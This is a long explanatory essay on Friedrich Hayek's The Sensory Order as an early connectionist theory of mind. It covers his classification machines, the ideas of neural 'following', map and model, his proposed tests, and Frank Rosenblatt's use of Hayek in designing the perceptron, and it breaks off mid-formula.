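# Hayek's The Sensory Order as an early connectionist theory of mind

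## What problem was Hayek trying to solve in The Sensory Order?

*The Sensory Order* (1952), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is about how a nervous system can give rise to a mind. Hayek proposed that the mind is a network of nerve connections that sorts incoming signals into kinds, and that experience forms the network. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt cited the book in his 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early model of a network that learns, and later readers have called Hayek a forerunner of the neural networks in today's artificial intelligence. How far they are right depends partly on the problem he was trying to solve, which goes back to his student years.

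Hayek (1899–1992) grew up in Vienna, earned doctorates there in law and political science, and later taught at the London School of Economics and the University of Chicago. He shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics and is best known among economists for his account of how prices communicate information. As a student, he was unsure whether to become an economist or a psychologist. He read psychology in 1919 and 1920, largely without guidance, briefly stained brain cells at an anatomy institute, and wrote a paper setting out his theory. An English version, "Contributions to a Theory of How Consciousness Develops", is published with his later book, *The Sensory Order*, in *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology* (2017).

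Hayek meant to put the draft away for a few years but left it for about thirty. According to the book's preface, the draft already "contains the whole principle of the theory", but he held it back because he felt he had the answer to an important problem and could not say precisely what the problem was. Work on the methods of the social sciences brought him back to it in the 1940s. When the new manuscript was almost finished, he came across a similar theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, and for a while he doubted whether to publish at all. He acknowledged that the book contains no new facts. He was fairly satisfied with the opening and closing chapters, which state the problem and draw the philosophical consequences. He called the middle chapters, which work out the neural mechanism, "more technical and more amateurish" than the rest.

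Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, was the author who mattered most to the young Hayek. In a recollection printed in Hayek and Bergmann's *Von Hayek, Bergmann, and Mayerhöfer* (2001), Hayek wrote that philosophical discussion in Vienna between 1918 and 1921 revolved essentially around Mach's ideas. *A Note on the Influence of Mach's Psychology in the Sensory Order* (Becchio, 2012) reports Hayek's explanation that Mach was the only author in whom students found arguments against a nebulous, metaphysical way of thinking that was spreading among scientists.

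Mach held that our knowledge of the world ultimately consists of simple sensations such as colours, tones and pressures. He also analysed how we perceive things in organised wholes. A tune sung from a higher starting note is still the same tune, for example, although every tone is different. While reading him, Hayek suddenly saw a conflict between this analysis of organisation and Mach's belief in elements. If relations and past experience explain so much of what we perceive, there is no need to assume elements as well. Most psychologists of the time accepted that experience adds to a sensation or modifies it, but they kept an original core of "pure" sensation. Hayek rejected this core and argued that a sensory quality is entirely an interpretation, acquired from the earlier experience of the individual or the species. In the 1920 draft he wrote that "we do not first have sensations which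 are then preserved by memory". A kind of bodily memory comes first and turns nerve impulses into sensations.

This led Hayek far from Mach's view. If sensations are neither simple nor constant, they cannot be what the world ultimately consists of, so Hayek concluded that we must assume an order of physical events apart from how they appear to us.

### Two ways of sorting the same events

The book starts from two ways of classifying events. The physical order, which physicists use, groups events that have similar effects on one another. The sensory order, which Hayek also calls the phenomenal order, groups events that appear alike to the senses. The same events can belong to both orders, but the two often group them differently.

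White light is Hayek's classic example of different things that appear alike. Infinitely many mixtures of light rays can produce the sensation of white. One mixture may contain the whole visible spectrum and another only a suitable blue and yellow. The two look the same to the eye, but a prism spreads the first into a rainbow and the second into two separate bands, so a physicist has to treat them as different.

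Conversely, the same stimulus, acting on the same sense organs, can produce different sensations when other stimuli act at the same time. A grey square looks lighter on a black page than on a white one, though it reflects the same light in both places. Hayek compares how the mind handles such cases to reading aloud in a language with irregular spelling, where the reader pronounces the same letters differently depending on the letters around them. English readers, for example, pronounce the *gh* in *ghost* and *laugh* differently, usually without noticing.

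The two orders differ even in their overall shape. Wavelengths of light lie along a line from short to long, but the colours people see form a circle, because purple, which corresponds to no single wavelength, fills the gap between violet and red. Physical and sensory dimensions also do not match one to one, since the pitch of a tone depends on its intensity as well as its frequency.

For Hayek, these mismatches between how things look and how they behave mean that we cannot explain why the world appears to us as it does by saying that it is like that. Physicists begin with the world as it appears and replace its groupings with ones that predict events better. Psychologists, he argued, have the converse task. They must begin with stimuli as physicists define them and show how an organism comes to sort them into the familiar colours, sounds and smells. Hayek was comparing the differences events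 make to each other with the differences they make to us. He distinguished this from the old contrast between appearance and reality, and thought it better to avoid the word "real".

Hayek thought the behaviourists were the psychologists most guilty of missing the problem. They proposed to study only bodily responses to physical stimuli and to leave subjective experience aside, but Hayek objected that none of them really did so. He repeats a story from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler about a behaviourist who insisted on calling a female bird "a stimulus" to the male. Physically, a female seen from the front, from behind or in the shade produces different patterns of light on different parts of the male's eye. Calling all of these one stimulus takes for granted the sorting that needs explaining. A consistent behaviourist would have to define every stimulus in physical terms and find out by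 experiment which ones an animal treats as the same. Hayek added that even a complete list of these groupings would describe what the apparatus of perception does without explaining how.

### Is there more to a colour than its relations?

Before looking for a mechanism, Hayek had to say what it must produce. He claimed that a sensory quality consists entirely of its relations to other qualities: what it resembles, what it contrasts with, and which other qualities and actions it leads to in different circumstances. Explaining all of those differences, he said, would leave nothing about sensory qualities unexplained.

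Many of the relations between sensory qualities cross from one sense to another. We call blue cool and red warm, and describe tones as bright or rough. In one experiment Hayek cites, people who at first thought it was nonsense to look for a tone as bright as the smell of lilac had no difficulty finding one. He takes this as evidence that the sensory order is a single system, so a complete description of any one quality would require describing all the others.

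Hayek rejects the opposing belief that each sensation has an "absolute" quality, which a person must experience in order to know. He names William James among its defenders and calls it a phantom problem. His argument begins with tests for colour-blindness, which check whether a man tells red from green, and red from other reds, as other people do. They don't try to discover how red looks to him in itself. No test could settle whether his red is "the same" as mine in some further sense, and Hayek regards the question as strictly meaningless. People can communicate only the differences between qualities, and can discuss only what they can communicate. An absolute attribute would also, by definition, make no difference to what follows from having one sensation rather than another, so a scientist would have nothing to explain.

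Hayek tests the argument on an example from a 1947 book by C. E. K. Mees. A scientist deaf from birth, who has never heard of music, watches a man play the violin. She uses instruments to discover that the strings vibrate and that the vibrations pass into the air. She records the changes in pressure, notices recurring groups of them, and eventually works out the forms of musical composition. Mees concluded that she would still have no approach to the absolute truth, because she would not know of sound as a sense.

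Hayek replies first that the deaf scientist could not have got as far as Mees supposes by studying air pressure alone. She would also have had to learn that musicians count all frequencies within a narrow band as one note, leave out the frequencies between these bands, hear some notes as similar, and accept certain sequences as versions of the same one. In learning this, she would already be learning part of the sensory order. Second, Hayek grants that she may still be missing a great deal, because hearing a few notes involves more distinctions than any description can list. But he says that whatever she lacks consists of further differences of the same sort, and that she could in principle ask about any one of them and get an answer.

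The obvious objection is that Hayek has left out what the experience is like. Suppose a surgeon gives the deaf scientist her hearing. When she first hears the violin, she seems to learn something that was missing from all her charts. On Hayek's account, she has suddenly acquired thousands of relations that nobody had managed to write down. That explains why she would be astonished, but it does not show that her astonishment has no other source. His premise that we can discuss only what we can communicate concerns what science can study, and someone who is sure of a quality from having it will not accept that it also limits what exists. In one passage, Hayek does not deny that sensory qualities may have attributes a deaf person can never learn about. He denies only that such incommunicable attributes can ever raise a scientific problem, which the objector could accept. Elsewhere he treats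 a quality as nothing more than its relations, and he needs this stronger claim for his next step.

### The order of nerve impulses

That step involves the nervous system, whose basic unit is the neuron, or nerve cell. A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that typically receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals onward. The signal is an all-or-nothing impulse, which a fibre transmits either at full strength or not at all. A synapse is the junction where a signal passes from one neuron to another. Some signals excite the next neuron and others inhibit it, and several weak signals arriving together can set off a neuron that none of them would set off alone. Hayek worked with an estimate of about ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, compared with a few million fibres leading in and out. He also assumed, as most physiologists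 of the time did, that connections between neurons form and change with use.

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Johannes Müller argued that what we sense depends on which nerve carries the impulse, not on what set it off. A blow on the eyeball, for example, produces a sensation of light. Many of his successors inferred that each nerve's impulses must have a special character, visual for those from the eye and auditory for those from the ear. Hayek thought this repeated the mistake Müller had corrected, by placing the quality of a sensation in the impulse instead of in the stimulus. The evidence suggested to him that impulses in different fibres, at least within one sense, are all alike. If a surgeon cut two sensory fibres and joined the lower part of each to the upper part of the other, the two would exchange their effects. An impulse's effect must therefore come from the position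 of its fibre in the whole system of connections.

Besides the physical and sensory orders, there is a neural order, the order of nerve fibres and the impulses running through them. It is part of the physical world in the wide sense, but Hayek reserves "physical order" for events outside the nervous system. He proposes that the neural and sensory orders are isomorphic. In mathematics, two systems are isomorphic when one can pair off their elements, each *a* in one system with a partner *f*(*a*) in the other, so that *a* stands in a given relation to *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) stands in the corresponding relation to *f*(*b*). The elements of the two systems can be made of different things and arranged differently in space.

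Hayek illustrates the point with a net of rubber threads, in which the knots are the elements and the threads are the connections. Stretching, twisting or crumpling the net leaves it isomorphic with its original form, so long as no thread breaks and no new knot forms. Hayek means a pattern in this sense when he writes of a pattern in the brain, so a person who sees a triangle need not have a triangular patch of activity in the brain. Unlike two points in space, two knots in different places can occupy the same position in the net, if they have threads to exactly the same other knots. Two nerve fibres can share a position in this way, and Hayek builds his account of how the network sorts signals on that possibility.

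The neural and sensory orders are isomorphic as whole systems. Individual impulses do not each correspond to a particular sensation, because an impulse's effect can depend on which other impulses are passing at the time. If each impulse did have its own sensation, the grey square would be impossible to explain. The neural order cannot also be isomorphic with the external physical order, because the sensory order would then match the physical order, and the case of white light shows that it does not.

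Hayek argues that the neural and sensory orders match, and then that they are identical. If every attribute of a sensory quality is a relation, the items in the sensory order have no features apart from their places in it. The neural order has the same places and relations, so a second set of mental items would add nothing. On this view, no single impulse is a thought or a colour. The mind is the complete order of neural processes, though he believed that nobody would ever be able to describe it in full. His conclusion depends on sensory qualities being entirely relational. If they have some part that cannot be communicated, as he half allowed they might in the case of the deaf scientist, the two orders could match perfectly without being identical. His explanation of how people and animals tell things apart would still hold, because it requires only that the orders match.

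Because Hayek defined a mind by its order, he also thought it at least conceivable that a mind could be built from any of several kinds of elements, whether electrical, chemical, or something else. The same order can exist in different materials. For example, a flock of birds and a swarm of fireflies can move in the same pattern.

Engineers have since built artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple units, usually simulated on a computer, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a simple version, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a threshold of 0.5, the total is 0.6 and the unit switches on. If the first weight is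 lowered to 0.6, the total falls to 0.4 and the unit stays off. Training is the repeated adjustment of the weights. In its most common form, a program compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. People choose the training procedure and the data, but in a large network they do not set the individual weights by hand.

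Connectionism is the view that cognition consists of activity passing through networks of simple units, with knowledge stored in the connections. Its supporters apply it to brains as well as machines. Hayek did not use the word, but in his 1920 draft he already called the connections between physiological elements "the primary phenomenon which creates the mental phenomena".

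## How does Hayek's network sort signals and learn from experience?

Hayek held that nerve impulses are all alike and carry no quality of their own, so his theory had to explain the differences between sensations entirely by the connections between nerve fibres. Before turning to nerves, he used a few simple machines to show how a system can sort such signals into kinds.

### Machines that create classes

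One of Hayek's imaginary machines sorts balls, dropping those with a diameter of 16, 18, 28, 31, 32 or 40 mm into receptacle A and those of 17, 22, 30 or 35 mm into receptacle B. The sizes follow no rule. For example, a 17 mm ball goes into B, although 16 and 18 mm balls go into A. Hayek also stipulates that the balls in A have nothing in common except what they share with all the other balls. They form a class only because the machine treats them all the same way.

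Hayek calls this classification, a process in which different events count as one kind solely because they produce the same effect in the system. He thought the usual word in psychology, "discrimination", was misleading because it suggests that an organism recognises groupings that are already there, whereas the ball machine creates its groupings.

A second machine works like a simplified telephone exchange. Each incoming wire leads permanently to one bell, and several wires can lead to the same bell. Signals that ring the same bell belong to the same class. The signals themselves can be identical, because the wire each one arrives on determines its class. Hayek also mentions a machine that already existed, the punched-card sorter, which statisticians could set to drop cards with different patterns of holes into the same box.

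These machines always assign a given event to the same single class. Sensations are harder to classify this way, because orange resembles both red and yellow, and a grey square looks lighter or darker depending on its background. Hayek therefore describes several kinds of "multiple classification", which a nervous system can combine.

An event can belong to several classes at once. Suppose the ball machine flashes coloured lights instead of using receptacles. A ball that sets off both a red and a green light belongs to the class of balls that set off red and to the class that set off green. Similarly, a wire in the telephone exchange can lead to more than one bell.

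The machine can also classify groups of signals, so that the effect of any one signal depends on which others arrive at about the same time. For example, a signal that produces a green light by itself might help to produce a blue one when combined with certain others.

Finally, the machine can work in relays, so that one stage's responses become the signals the next stage sorts. The second stage then produces classes of classes, which a third stage can sort, and so on. Hayek thought this was probably the most important feature of the nervous system as a sorting device.

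### From wires to nerves

A nervous system has to acquire its own wiring, unlike a telephone exchange, whose builder decides which wire rings which bell. Hayek drew on the physiology of his day to explain how this happens.

An all-or-nothing impulse works like a trigger, releasing energy stored in the next cell rather than passing on its own. Weak impulses can add up when they arrive together through different fibres or follow one another quickly down the same one, which physiologists call summation. Summation leads Hayek to distinguish effective connections, which can set off the next neuron unaided, from potential connections, which need support from other impulses. Potential connections let a network respond to combinations of impulses. A neuron that fires only when two particular fibres are active together does the same job as the blue light on the machine.

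New connections form between neurons that are active at the same time. Hayek called this an almost universally accepted hypothesis, and thought that nobody could explain conditioned reflexes without it, such as a dog salivating at a bell it has often heard just before eating. He left open whether a new connection is a physical change in the tissue or a lasting circular flow of impulses through existing channels. Since two neurons that are active together stand in the same relation to each other, he inferred that connections run both ways. If the first neuron comes to excite the second, the second also comes to excite the first, perhaps through a separate channel.

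Hayek had no corresponding rule for inhibition. He accepted that some connections suppress activity, but admitted that there did not seem to be even a plausible hypothesis about when they form.

Hayek begins with a greatly simplified account. He follows a single impulse into an otherwise quiet brain, though he doubted that a lone impulse would produce any sensation. He also ignores the muscles, treats the brain as having only one level, and leaves out the timing of impulses almost entirely. He later restores most of what he left out, except timing, which he thought very important but too poorly understood to include.

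### What makes two impulses alike

When an impulse reaches the brain, it sets off further impulses through the connections it has already acquired. Hayek calls these further impulses its "following". They correspond to other stimuli that have usually accompanied the stimulus behind the original impulse. Two impulses with exactly the same following have the same effect, so they count as the same kind of event. They are similar if their followings partly overlap and different if their followings share nothing.

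A small example, not taken from Hayek, shows how this works. Suppose that impulse *a* evokes units 1, 2 and 3, where a unit is a neuron or a small group of neurons. Impulse *b* evokes units 2, 3 and 4, and impulse *c* evokes units 7 and 8. Impulses *a* and *b* share two of the four units they evoke between them, while *a* and *c* share none of their five. The network therefore treats *a* and *b* as similar and *a* and *c* as different, even if all three impulses are physically identical.

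Now suppose that the stimulus behind *a* starts to occur regularly with stimuli that activate units 7 and 8. Neurons that are active together form connections, so *a* comes to evoke 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8.

| Pair | Units shared before | Units shared after |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| *a* and *c* | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| *b* and *c* | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

*a* is now slightly closer to *c* than to *b*, although neither *b* nor *c* has changed. It resembles both, but *b* and *c* still don't resemble each other. Hayek points out that similarity often works like this, because *a* may share one set of connections with *b* and a different set with *c*. He gives no formula for similarity, so the fractions in the table are only a convenient measure.

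If *a* had instead acquired unit 4, and *b* unit 1, both would evoke units 1 to 4 and the network could not tell them apart. When Hayek first worked on the theory, he thought he had found a real case of this in his own mouth, though by 1952 he could no longer check it. Upper and lower teeth that meet are almost always under pressure at the same time, and he could not tell which of the two was being pressed until he touched them with a finger.

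What the network learns about one impulse also spreads to others. Suppose unit 2 acquires a connection to a new unit, 9, on occasions when *a* is active. Since *b* also evokes unit 2, it will now tend to evoke unit 9, even if the stimulus for *b* has never occurred together with whatever activates unit 9. Hayek uses this to explain why an animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will often respond to similar ones without further training.

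The classes in a nervous system are less arbitrary than those in the ball machine, because there are usually reasons why stimuli occur together. Light of one wavelength usually arrives mixed with light of neighbouring wavelengths. A single object may press on the skin and warm it, and the same chemicals often act on the mouth and the nose. Some stimuli tend to arrive when the body is in a particular state. The followings come to record how often these stimuli and bodily states have occurred together. Two impulses can become alike without ever occurring together, if each has become connected to the same third impulse on different occasions.

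Hayek found a hint of this idea in the philosopher James Mill, who suggested in 1829 that resemblance might be only a special case of things frequently occurring together. His son, John Stuart Mill, thought this perhaps the least successful simplification in his father's book. The son has an obvious point, since thunder regularly accompanies lightning but does not resemble it. Hayek can answer that the two belong together in some classes but apart in many others. Connections among visual impulses are especially dense, so lightning shares far more of its following with other sights than with thunder. That answer is reasonable, but it makes likeness depend on how much two followings overlap and in which respects. Without a measure of overlap, the theory cannot predict how alike two particular sensations will seem.

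The same principle explains how we recognise patterns. A group of impulses can have a following that none of its members has alone. When different pairs of impulses share a following, the network has classified the relation between the members of each pair. We recognise a tune sung from a higher starting note because the steps from one tone to the next belong to the same classes as before. Hayek thought that recognising a tune requires the same kind of explanation as recognising a single tone, whereas gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive organised wholes, had treated such cases as a special problem.

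Many of the impulses in a following carry information about what the body is doing. A bright light makes the pupil contract, and the brain receives a signal of the contraction along with the signal from the eye. After enough repetitions, the light can evoke the contraction signal even if the pupil does not contract. Hayek compares the higher centres of the brain to a passenger in a car. The passenger comes to associate a red traffic light with the feeling of slowing down, and before long he notices only when the car fails to slow.

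### Linkages and the map

An impulse that reaches the higher centres for the first time, before any connections have formed there, has no following. It therefore has no sensory quality, and the animal cannot experience it as anything. The impulse can still form connections, which Hayek calls "linkages", with other impulses that arrive at the same moment. He thought "experience" was the wrong word for how linkages form because it suggests that sensations already exist, whereas in his theory the linkages form first and make later sensations possible.

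In Hayek's account, remembering something means having connections that can produce a similar pattern of impulses again. He contrasted this with a common idea of memory as storage, in which each experience puts an image into the brain that stays there until the person recalls it. He argued that nobody knew of any physiological mechanism that could retain anything except connections between events.

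Over time, the linkages form a lasting structure of connections that Hayek calls the "map". It roughly reproduces the relations between past stimuli. Like a diagram of a railway network, it shows which points connect, but the distances between them have no meaning. As the map becomes denser, each new linkage changes its general character less.

The map is also inaccurate, for several reasons. The sense organs respond to only some physical events and fail to distinguish between some that are physically different. An animal meets only the stimuli in its own surroundings, which may not be typical of the world. Many of the signals that reach its brain come from its own body. Some connections form more easily than others because of how the brain is built. Lower centres also sort many of the signals to serve their own functions before the signals reach the higher centres. No two people have quite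 the same map, but their maps are usually similar enough for them to understand each other.

Hayek later admits that even "map" is misleading, because it suggests a picture of particular surroundings. The lasting connections are more like a construction set, which supplies the parts for representing any situation the animal may meet. He also calls them a theory of how the world works.

### What the species supplies

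The explanation so far starts with an animal whose neurons can form connections but have not yet formed any. Hayek chose this starting point for simplicity and knew that it was wrong for much of the nervous system. For example, a decapitated frog can still wipe a drop of acid off its back. Its lower centres sort the signals from the skin well enough to guide the leg, though perhaps for no other purpose.

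Hayek expected most responses that run through the lowest centres to be inherited and most that run through the highest to be learned, with exceptions in both directions. For example, fairly simple chemical stimuli can set off the whole pattern of maternal behaviour in a rat, and a learned action can become almost automatic with enough repetition.

Nativists held that the order of our sensations is inborn, and empiricists held that we acquire it. Hayek thought both sides had confused two questions. The first is how much of the order each individual has to learn. He thought this probably had no general answer, since what one species inherits another may have to learn. The second is whether the whole order results from the effects of the outside world, either on the individual or on its ancestors. On that question he was definitely an empiricist.

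This makes his claim that experience forms the mind weaker than it first sounds, because "experience" includes the history of the species. It also leaves a gap, because the rule that neurons active together become connected can explain how an animal acquires a connection, but not how its offspring are born with it. Natural selection might explain that, but it works by removing animals with unsuitable wiring, not by recording which stimuli occur together. Hayek says the same general principle may operate in both cases, and declines to take sides on how evolution works. His theory therefore describes a learning mechanism only for the individual.

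### The model and its predictions

The map would still exist if every impulse in the brain stopped. It records what kinds of things have tended to go together in the past, but not where the animal is now. To represent that, Hayek introduces the "model", the pattern of impulses running through the map at a given moment. He compares the map to the board in a war game and the model to the pieces in their current positions, which mean something only in relation to the board. He also imagines that the moving pieces leave tracks that gradually alter the board.

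When a new signal reaches the higher levels of the brain, many impulses are already running there. The signal mainly adjusts this activity, and only part of the result reaches the muscles. The model therefore changes how the animal responds to everything that follows. A ball rolling out from between two parked cars means something different to a driver who already expects a child to run into the road than to one who is looking for a parking space.

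The model also represents the near future, because each impulse in it evokes others that stand for what has usually come next. New signals from the senses then confirm or correct these expectations. Hayek concluded that an organism lives "as much in a world of expectation as in a world of 'fact'", even without being conscious of it.

Lewis (2016) examined several drafts of the book and argues that Hayek drew on then-recent work by Kenneth Craik for his account of how a model in the brain forms expectations. Hayek refers to Craik several times in this part of the book. Craik was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

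Hayek uses the model to explain an animal's purposeful behavior without assuming a separate inner planner. Suppose a hungry dog smells food on the other side of a fence. The smell and the sight of the place evoke impulses that stand for various possible outcomes, including eating. Hunger also evokes the impulses that stand for eating. The two streams of impulses add together, so the representation of eating becomes stronger than the others and begins to guide what the dog does.

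The dog still has to find a way to the food. Walking straight ahead has often led to food before, so the model starts to represent the dog doing that. But the sight of the fence evokes impulses that represent the dog stopping there. The dog cannot be in both places at once, so the two chains of impulses cancel out, and the model then represents another route. If several routes remain, the dog takes the path of least resistance, which also depends on the effort and discomfort expected on each route. As the dog moves, its brain compares the signals from its senses with what the model led it to expect, and any difference prompts a correction.

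Hayek mentions machines that already did something similar, such as automatic pilots and the devices that predicted where an anti-aircraft gun should aim. He thought their purposive behaviour differed from that of brains only in degree, although they took account of far fewer facts and could not learn from experience.

Hayek's explanation of the dog's behaviour relies heavily on impulses that cancel each other out. Without this inhibition, the model would represent the dog both eating the food and standing at the fence. One of the most useful abilities in his theory therefore depends on inhibitory connections, but these are the kind he could explain least, because he has no account of how an animal learns which impulses should inhibit which others.

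### When expectations fail

An animal that groups events into classes has much less to learn. Hayek imagines three groups of ten events each, where any combination of one event from each group produces the same result. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such combinations. An animal that treated every event as unique would have to learn each combination separately. If it already treats the events within each group as alike, it can predict the other 999 from a single experience.

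The saving depends on grouping the events correctly. If one event in the first group does not help to produce X, the animal will be wrong about all 100 combinations that contain it. Hayek expected such mistakes because the map is only a rough guide to how things affect one another.

People form new classes in response to experience, as physicists did with the different kinds of white light. Hayek calls this reclassification and thinks abstract concepts arise from it. The senses sort stimuli, and thought then sorts the results again according to relations people have consciously noticed. He regards both as the same kind of process at different levels. The classes the senses use also keep changing, though more slowly. In his view, everything we know about the world is "of the nature of theories", and experience can only change those theories.

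Hayek explains the result of reclassification more fully than its mechanism. Simultaneous activity creates connections, but when an expectation fails, something also has to determine which connections should change and in what direction. For movements, Hayek says that the difference between what the animal expected and what happened acts as a further stimulus and leads to a correction. He does not turn this into a rule for changing the map. An animal could therefore correct its step without correcting the mistaken classification that led it to step in the wrong place.

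### How could anyone test this?

Hayek did not think that any single experiment could settle whether his theory was correct. He first listed some known facts that it would explain. For instance, damage to a limited part of the cortex often weakens many abilities a little instead of removing one completely, and people can sometimes relearn a lost ability by using other fibres. We would expect both findings if each ability depends on connections spread across much of the brain, but the findings do not show that those connections also create the qualities of sensations.

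Hayek's main prediction is that new connections can change a sensory quality. If a chemist learns to tell apart two smells that nobody has distinguished before, Hayek holds that she has created a new quality. On the usual view, the two sensations were different all along and she has only learned to notice the difference.

Hayek found some support in earlier work. In the 1850s A. W. Volkmann studied how far apart two points on the skin must be for a person to feel them as two. Practice greatly reduced this distance, and also reduced it at the matching place on the other side of the body. Later experimenters had people wear spectacles that inverted or distorted what they saw. After a long time, the wearers came to connect what they saw with their other senses in a new way. Hayek thought these were perhaps the most significant findings available. They show that experience can change how the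 senses fit together, which is an important part of his theory but not all of it.

Other findings were harder for Hayek to explain. People born blind who gained their sight through an operation had to learn to recognise objects, but could apparently tell colours apart from the start. This is surprising if colours depend entirely on acquired connections. Hayek replied that these patients had cataracts and had been able to see shades of light, and probably colours, before the operation. The cases are therefore poor evidence against his theory, and they cannot support it either.

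Studies of musical pitch raised another difficulty. People improved only if they found out whether their answers were right, and hearing the tones repeatedly was not enough. Hayek reports this finding without discussing what it means for the rule of simultaneous activity. He might say that learning the result gives each tone something different to become connected with. But the finding suggests that people need information about their mistakes, which his rule does not mention.

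Hayek proposed a new experiment with smell, because he believed civilised people use much less of this sense than they could. The experimenter would choose two smells that a trained person can tell apart and an untrained person cannot. Untrained volunteers would always meet one smell on waking, when warm, rested and about to eat, with the same colours and sounds around them. They would meet the other late in the afternoon, outdoors, when active, excited, cold and hungry, with different sights and sounds. A control group would meet both smells under the same conditions. If Hayek is right, the first group should learn to tell the smells apart much faster than the control group, because each smell would acquire a different following. He ruled out animals as subjects because, although an animal might learn to respond differently to two smells, nobody could ask it whether they had smelled the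 same to it beforehand.

A clear failure would count against Hayek's theory that different sensory qualities come from different connections. A success would be harder to interpret, because the volunteers could report that two smells now seemed different, but not whether training had created the difference or only helped them notice it. William James had already suggested that linking two sensations with different things helps a person tell them apart, but he did not conclude that the links create the sensations.

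Heinrich Klüver, the psychologist who wrote the introduction to Hayek's book, names two rival theories that would disprove Hayek's if experiments confirmed them. The German zoologist Richard Semon held that each experience leaves a lasting trace, which he called an engram, in living tissue. In the biologist Paul Weiss's "resonance" theory, nerve signals differ in character and each muscle responds only to the signals that suit it, much as a radio responds to the station it is tuned to. Klüver does not explain the conflict, but if signals differ in character, an impulse's effect no longer depends only on where its fibre leads. Semon's traces would conflict with Hayek's theory if they could preserve an experience in some form other than connections between nerve cells.

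## What did Rosenblatt take from Hayek when he designed the perceptron?

Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published *The Perceptron* (1958) six years after Hayek's book. He presented his network to psychologists as a simplified model of the brain and named Hayek among the people whose ideas lay behind it. Hayek had given no measure of how far two followings overlap, so nobody could use his theory to predict how alike two sensations would seem. Rosenblatt described a much simpler network and worked out that kind of overlap from a handful of numbers.

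Rosenblatt wanted to know in what form a brain stores information, and how that information affects what an animal recognises and does. Some theorists believed that the brain stores coded images of past stimuli and recognises a new stimulus by comparing it with them. Anyone who knew the code could in principle recover the images. Others, in the tradition of British empiricism, thought that the brain may keep no images and that learning leaves only new connections. A familiar stimulus then activates the right response through those connections, without a search for a match. Rosenblatt took the second view, which he called "connectionist". Hayek had also taken it when he rejected the idea of memory as a store of images.

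### The wording of the citation

Rosenblatt divided earlier theorists by their methods. Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and others treated neurons as on-off switches and used symbolic logic to design networks that carried out exact functions. Their designs needed wiring and timing far more precise than biologists found in brains, and Rosenblatt doubted that small improvements would help. Hebb, Peter Milner, John Eccles and Hayek had thought about the biological nervous system in its natural surroundings. Rosenblatt found these writers "less exact in their formulations and far from rigorous in their analysis", so readers often could not tell whether the systems described would work.

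He therefore read them for hints about what to investigate, and found the "most suggestive work" for his own theory in Hebb and Hayek. Pasquinelli (2021), in *How to Make a Class*, credits Hayek with the most systematic treatise on connectionism, which is much more credit than Rosenblatt gave him. When Rosenblatt compares his theory with its rivals at the end of his own paper, he no longer mentions Hayek and credits only Hebb as "a source of inspiration". He adds that even Hebb never produced a model that could be used to predict behaviour.

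Between these two passages, Rosenblatt sets out the position on which he based the perceptron. He attributes it in particular to Hebb, Hayek, the English researcher A. M. Uttley, who designed machines that classify signals, and W. Ross Ashby, who wrote *Design for a Brain* (1952). Rosenblatt summarises the position as five assumptions, which the table compares with *The Sensory Order*. Hayek numbers the book's paragraphs by chapter.

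| Rosenblatt's assumption | Nearest passages in Hayek | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The networks used in learning differ between individuals, and their wiring at birth is largely random | Connections arise in the development of the species and the individual (2.46, 2.49) | Poor on randomness |
| Activity causes lasting changes in neurons, which alter the chance that a stimulus to one set of cells will set off another set | Impulses that occur together create connections, through a change in structure or in function (2.47) | Good |
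| After many stimuli, similar ones tend to have pathways to the same cells and dissimilar ones to different cells | Events belong to one class solely because they produce the same effect (2.34) | Partial |
| Reward and punishment may help or hinder the forming of connections | Impulses need only occur at the same time (2.46–2.47) | Poor |
| Similar stimuli activate the same cells, and what counts as similar depends on the perceiving system and its environment | Sorting creates the distinctions (2.32), and a quality depends on an impulse's place among acquired connections (2.49) | Very good |

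Rosenblatt and Hayek agree most closely on similarity, which both say depends on the perceiver. Rosenblatt wrote that similarity need not belong to any formal or geometrical class of stimuli, and that the structure of the system and the stimuli around it largely determine the "things" into which it divides the world. Hayek had avoided the word "discrimination" for the same reason. They differ slightly over the order of explanation. In his assumption about pathways, Rosenblatt starts with stimuli that are already similar in some sense and says that they come to share cells, whereas Hayek holds that sharing an effect makes stimuli similar. Rosenblatt moves closer to Hayek's view by adding that "similar" must be defined in terms of the particular physical system.

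The perceptron starts with random wiring, which has no counterpart in Hayek's theory. For Hayek, the first impulse to reach the higher centres has no "following", meaning that it evokes no other impulses. In a perceptron, the first picture already activates a scattered set of cells and a second picture activates a partly different set, so learning can start from differences that already exist.

Rosenblatt says only that reward and punishment may help or hinder a process already under way. His version fits better than Hayek's with the finding that people improve their sense of pitch only when they learn whether their answers were right. Rosenblatt drew the list from four authors and did not say which of them supplied which assumption, so neither misfit shows that he misread Hayek.

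### Units, thresholds and values

The simplest perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units make up a "retina", and each is on when light falls on it and off otherwise. Association units receive signals from sensory units scattered at random over the retina. Some of these connections excite the association unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches its threshold. Response units receive signals from large random sets of association units. The activity of the response units is the network's answer, for instance "1" for a square and "0" for a circle.

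Because the wiring is random, one can calculate in advance about how many association units a picture will activate, but not which ones. Suppose that light falls on 30% of the retina and that a unit has three excitatory inputs, no inhibitory ones and a threshold of 2. Each input is then on with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly two are on is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance that all three are on is 0.3³ = 0.027. The unit therefore fires with probability 0.216, so in a perceptron with 1,000 such units about 216 would fire. Raising the threshold to 3 would cut the number to about 27. Adding one inhibitory input to each unit, with the threshold still at 2, would cut it to about 159.

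Rosenblatt called this probability *P*ₐ. For a unit with *x* excitatory inputs, *y* inhibitory inputs and threshold *θ*, and a picture that lights a proportion *R* of a large retina, it is

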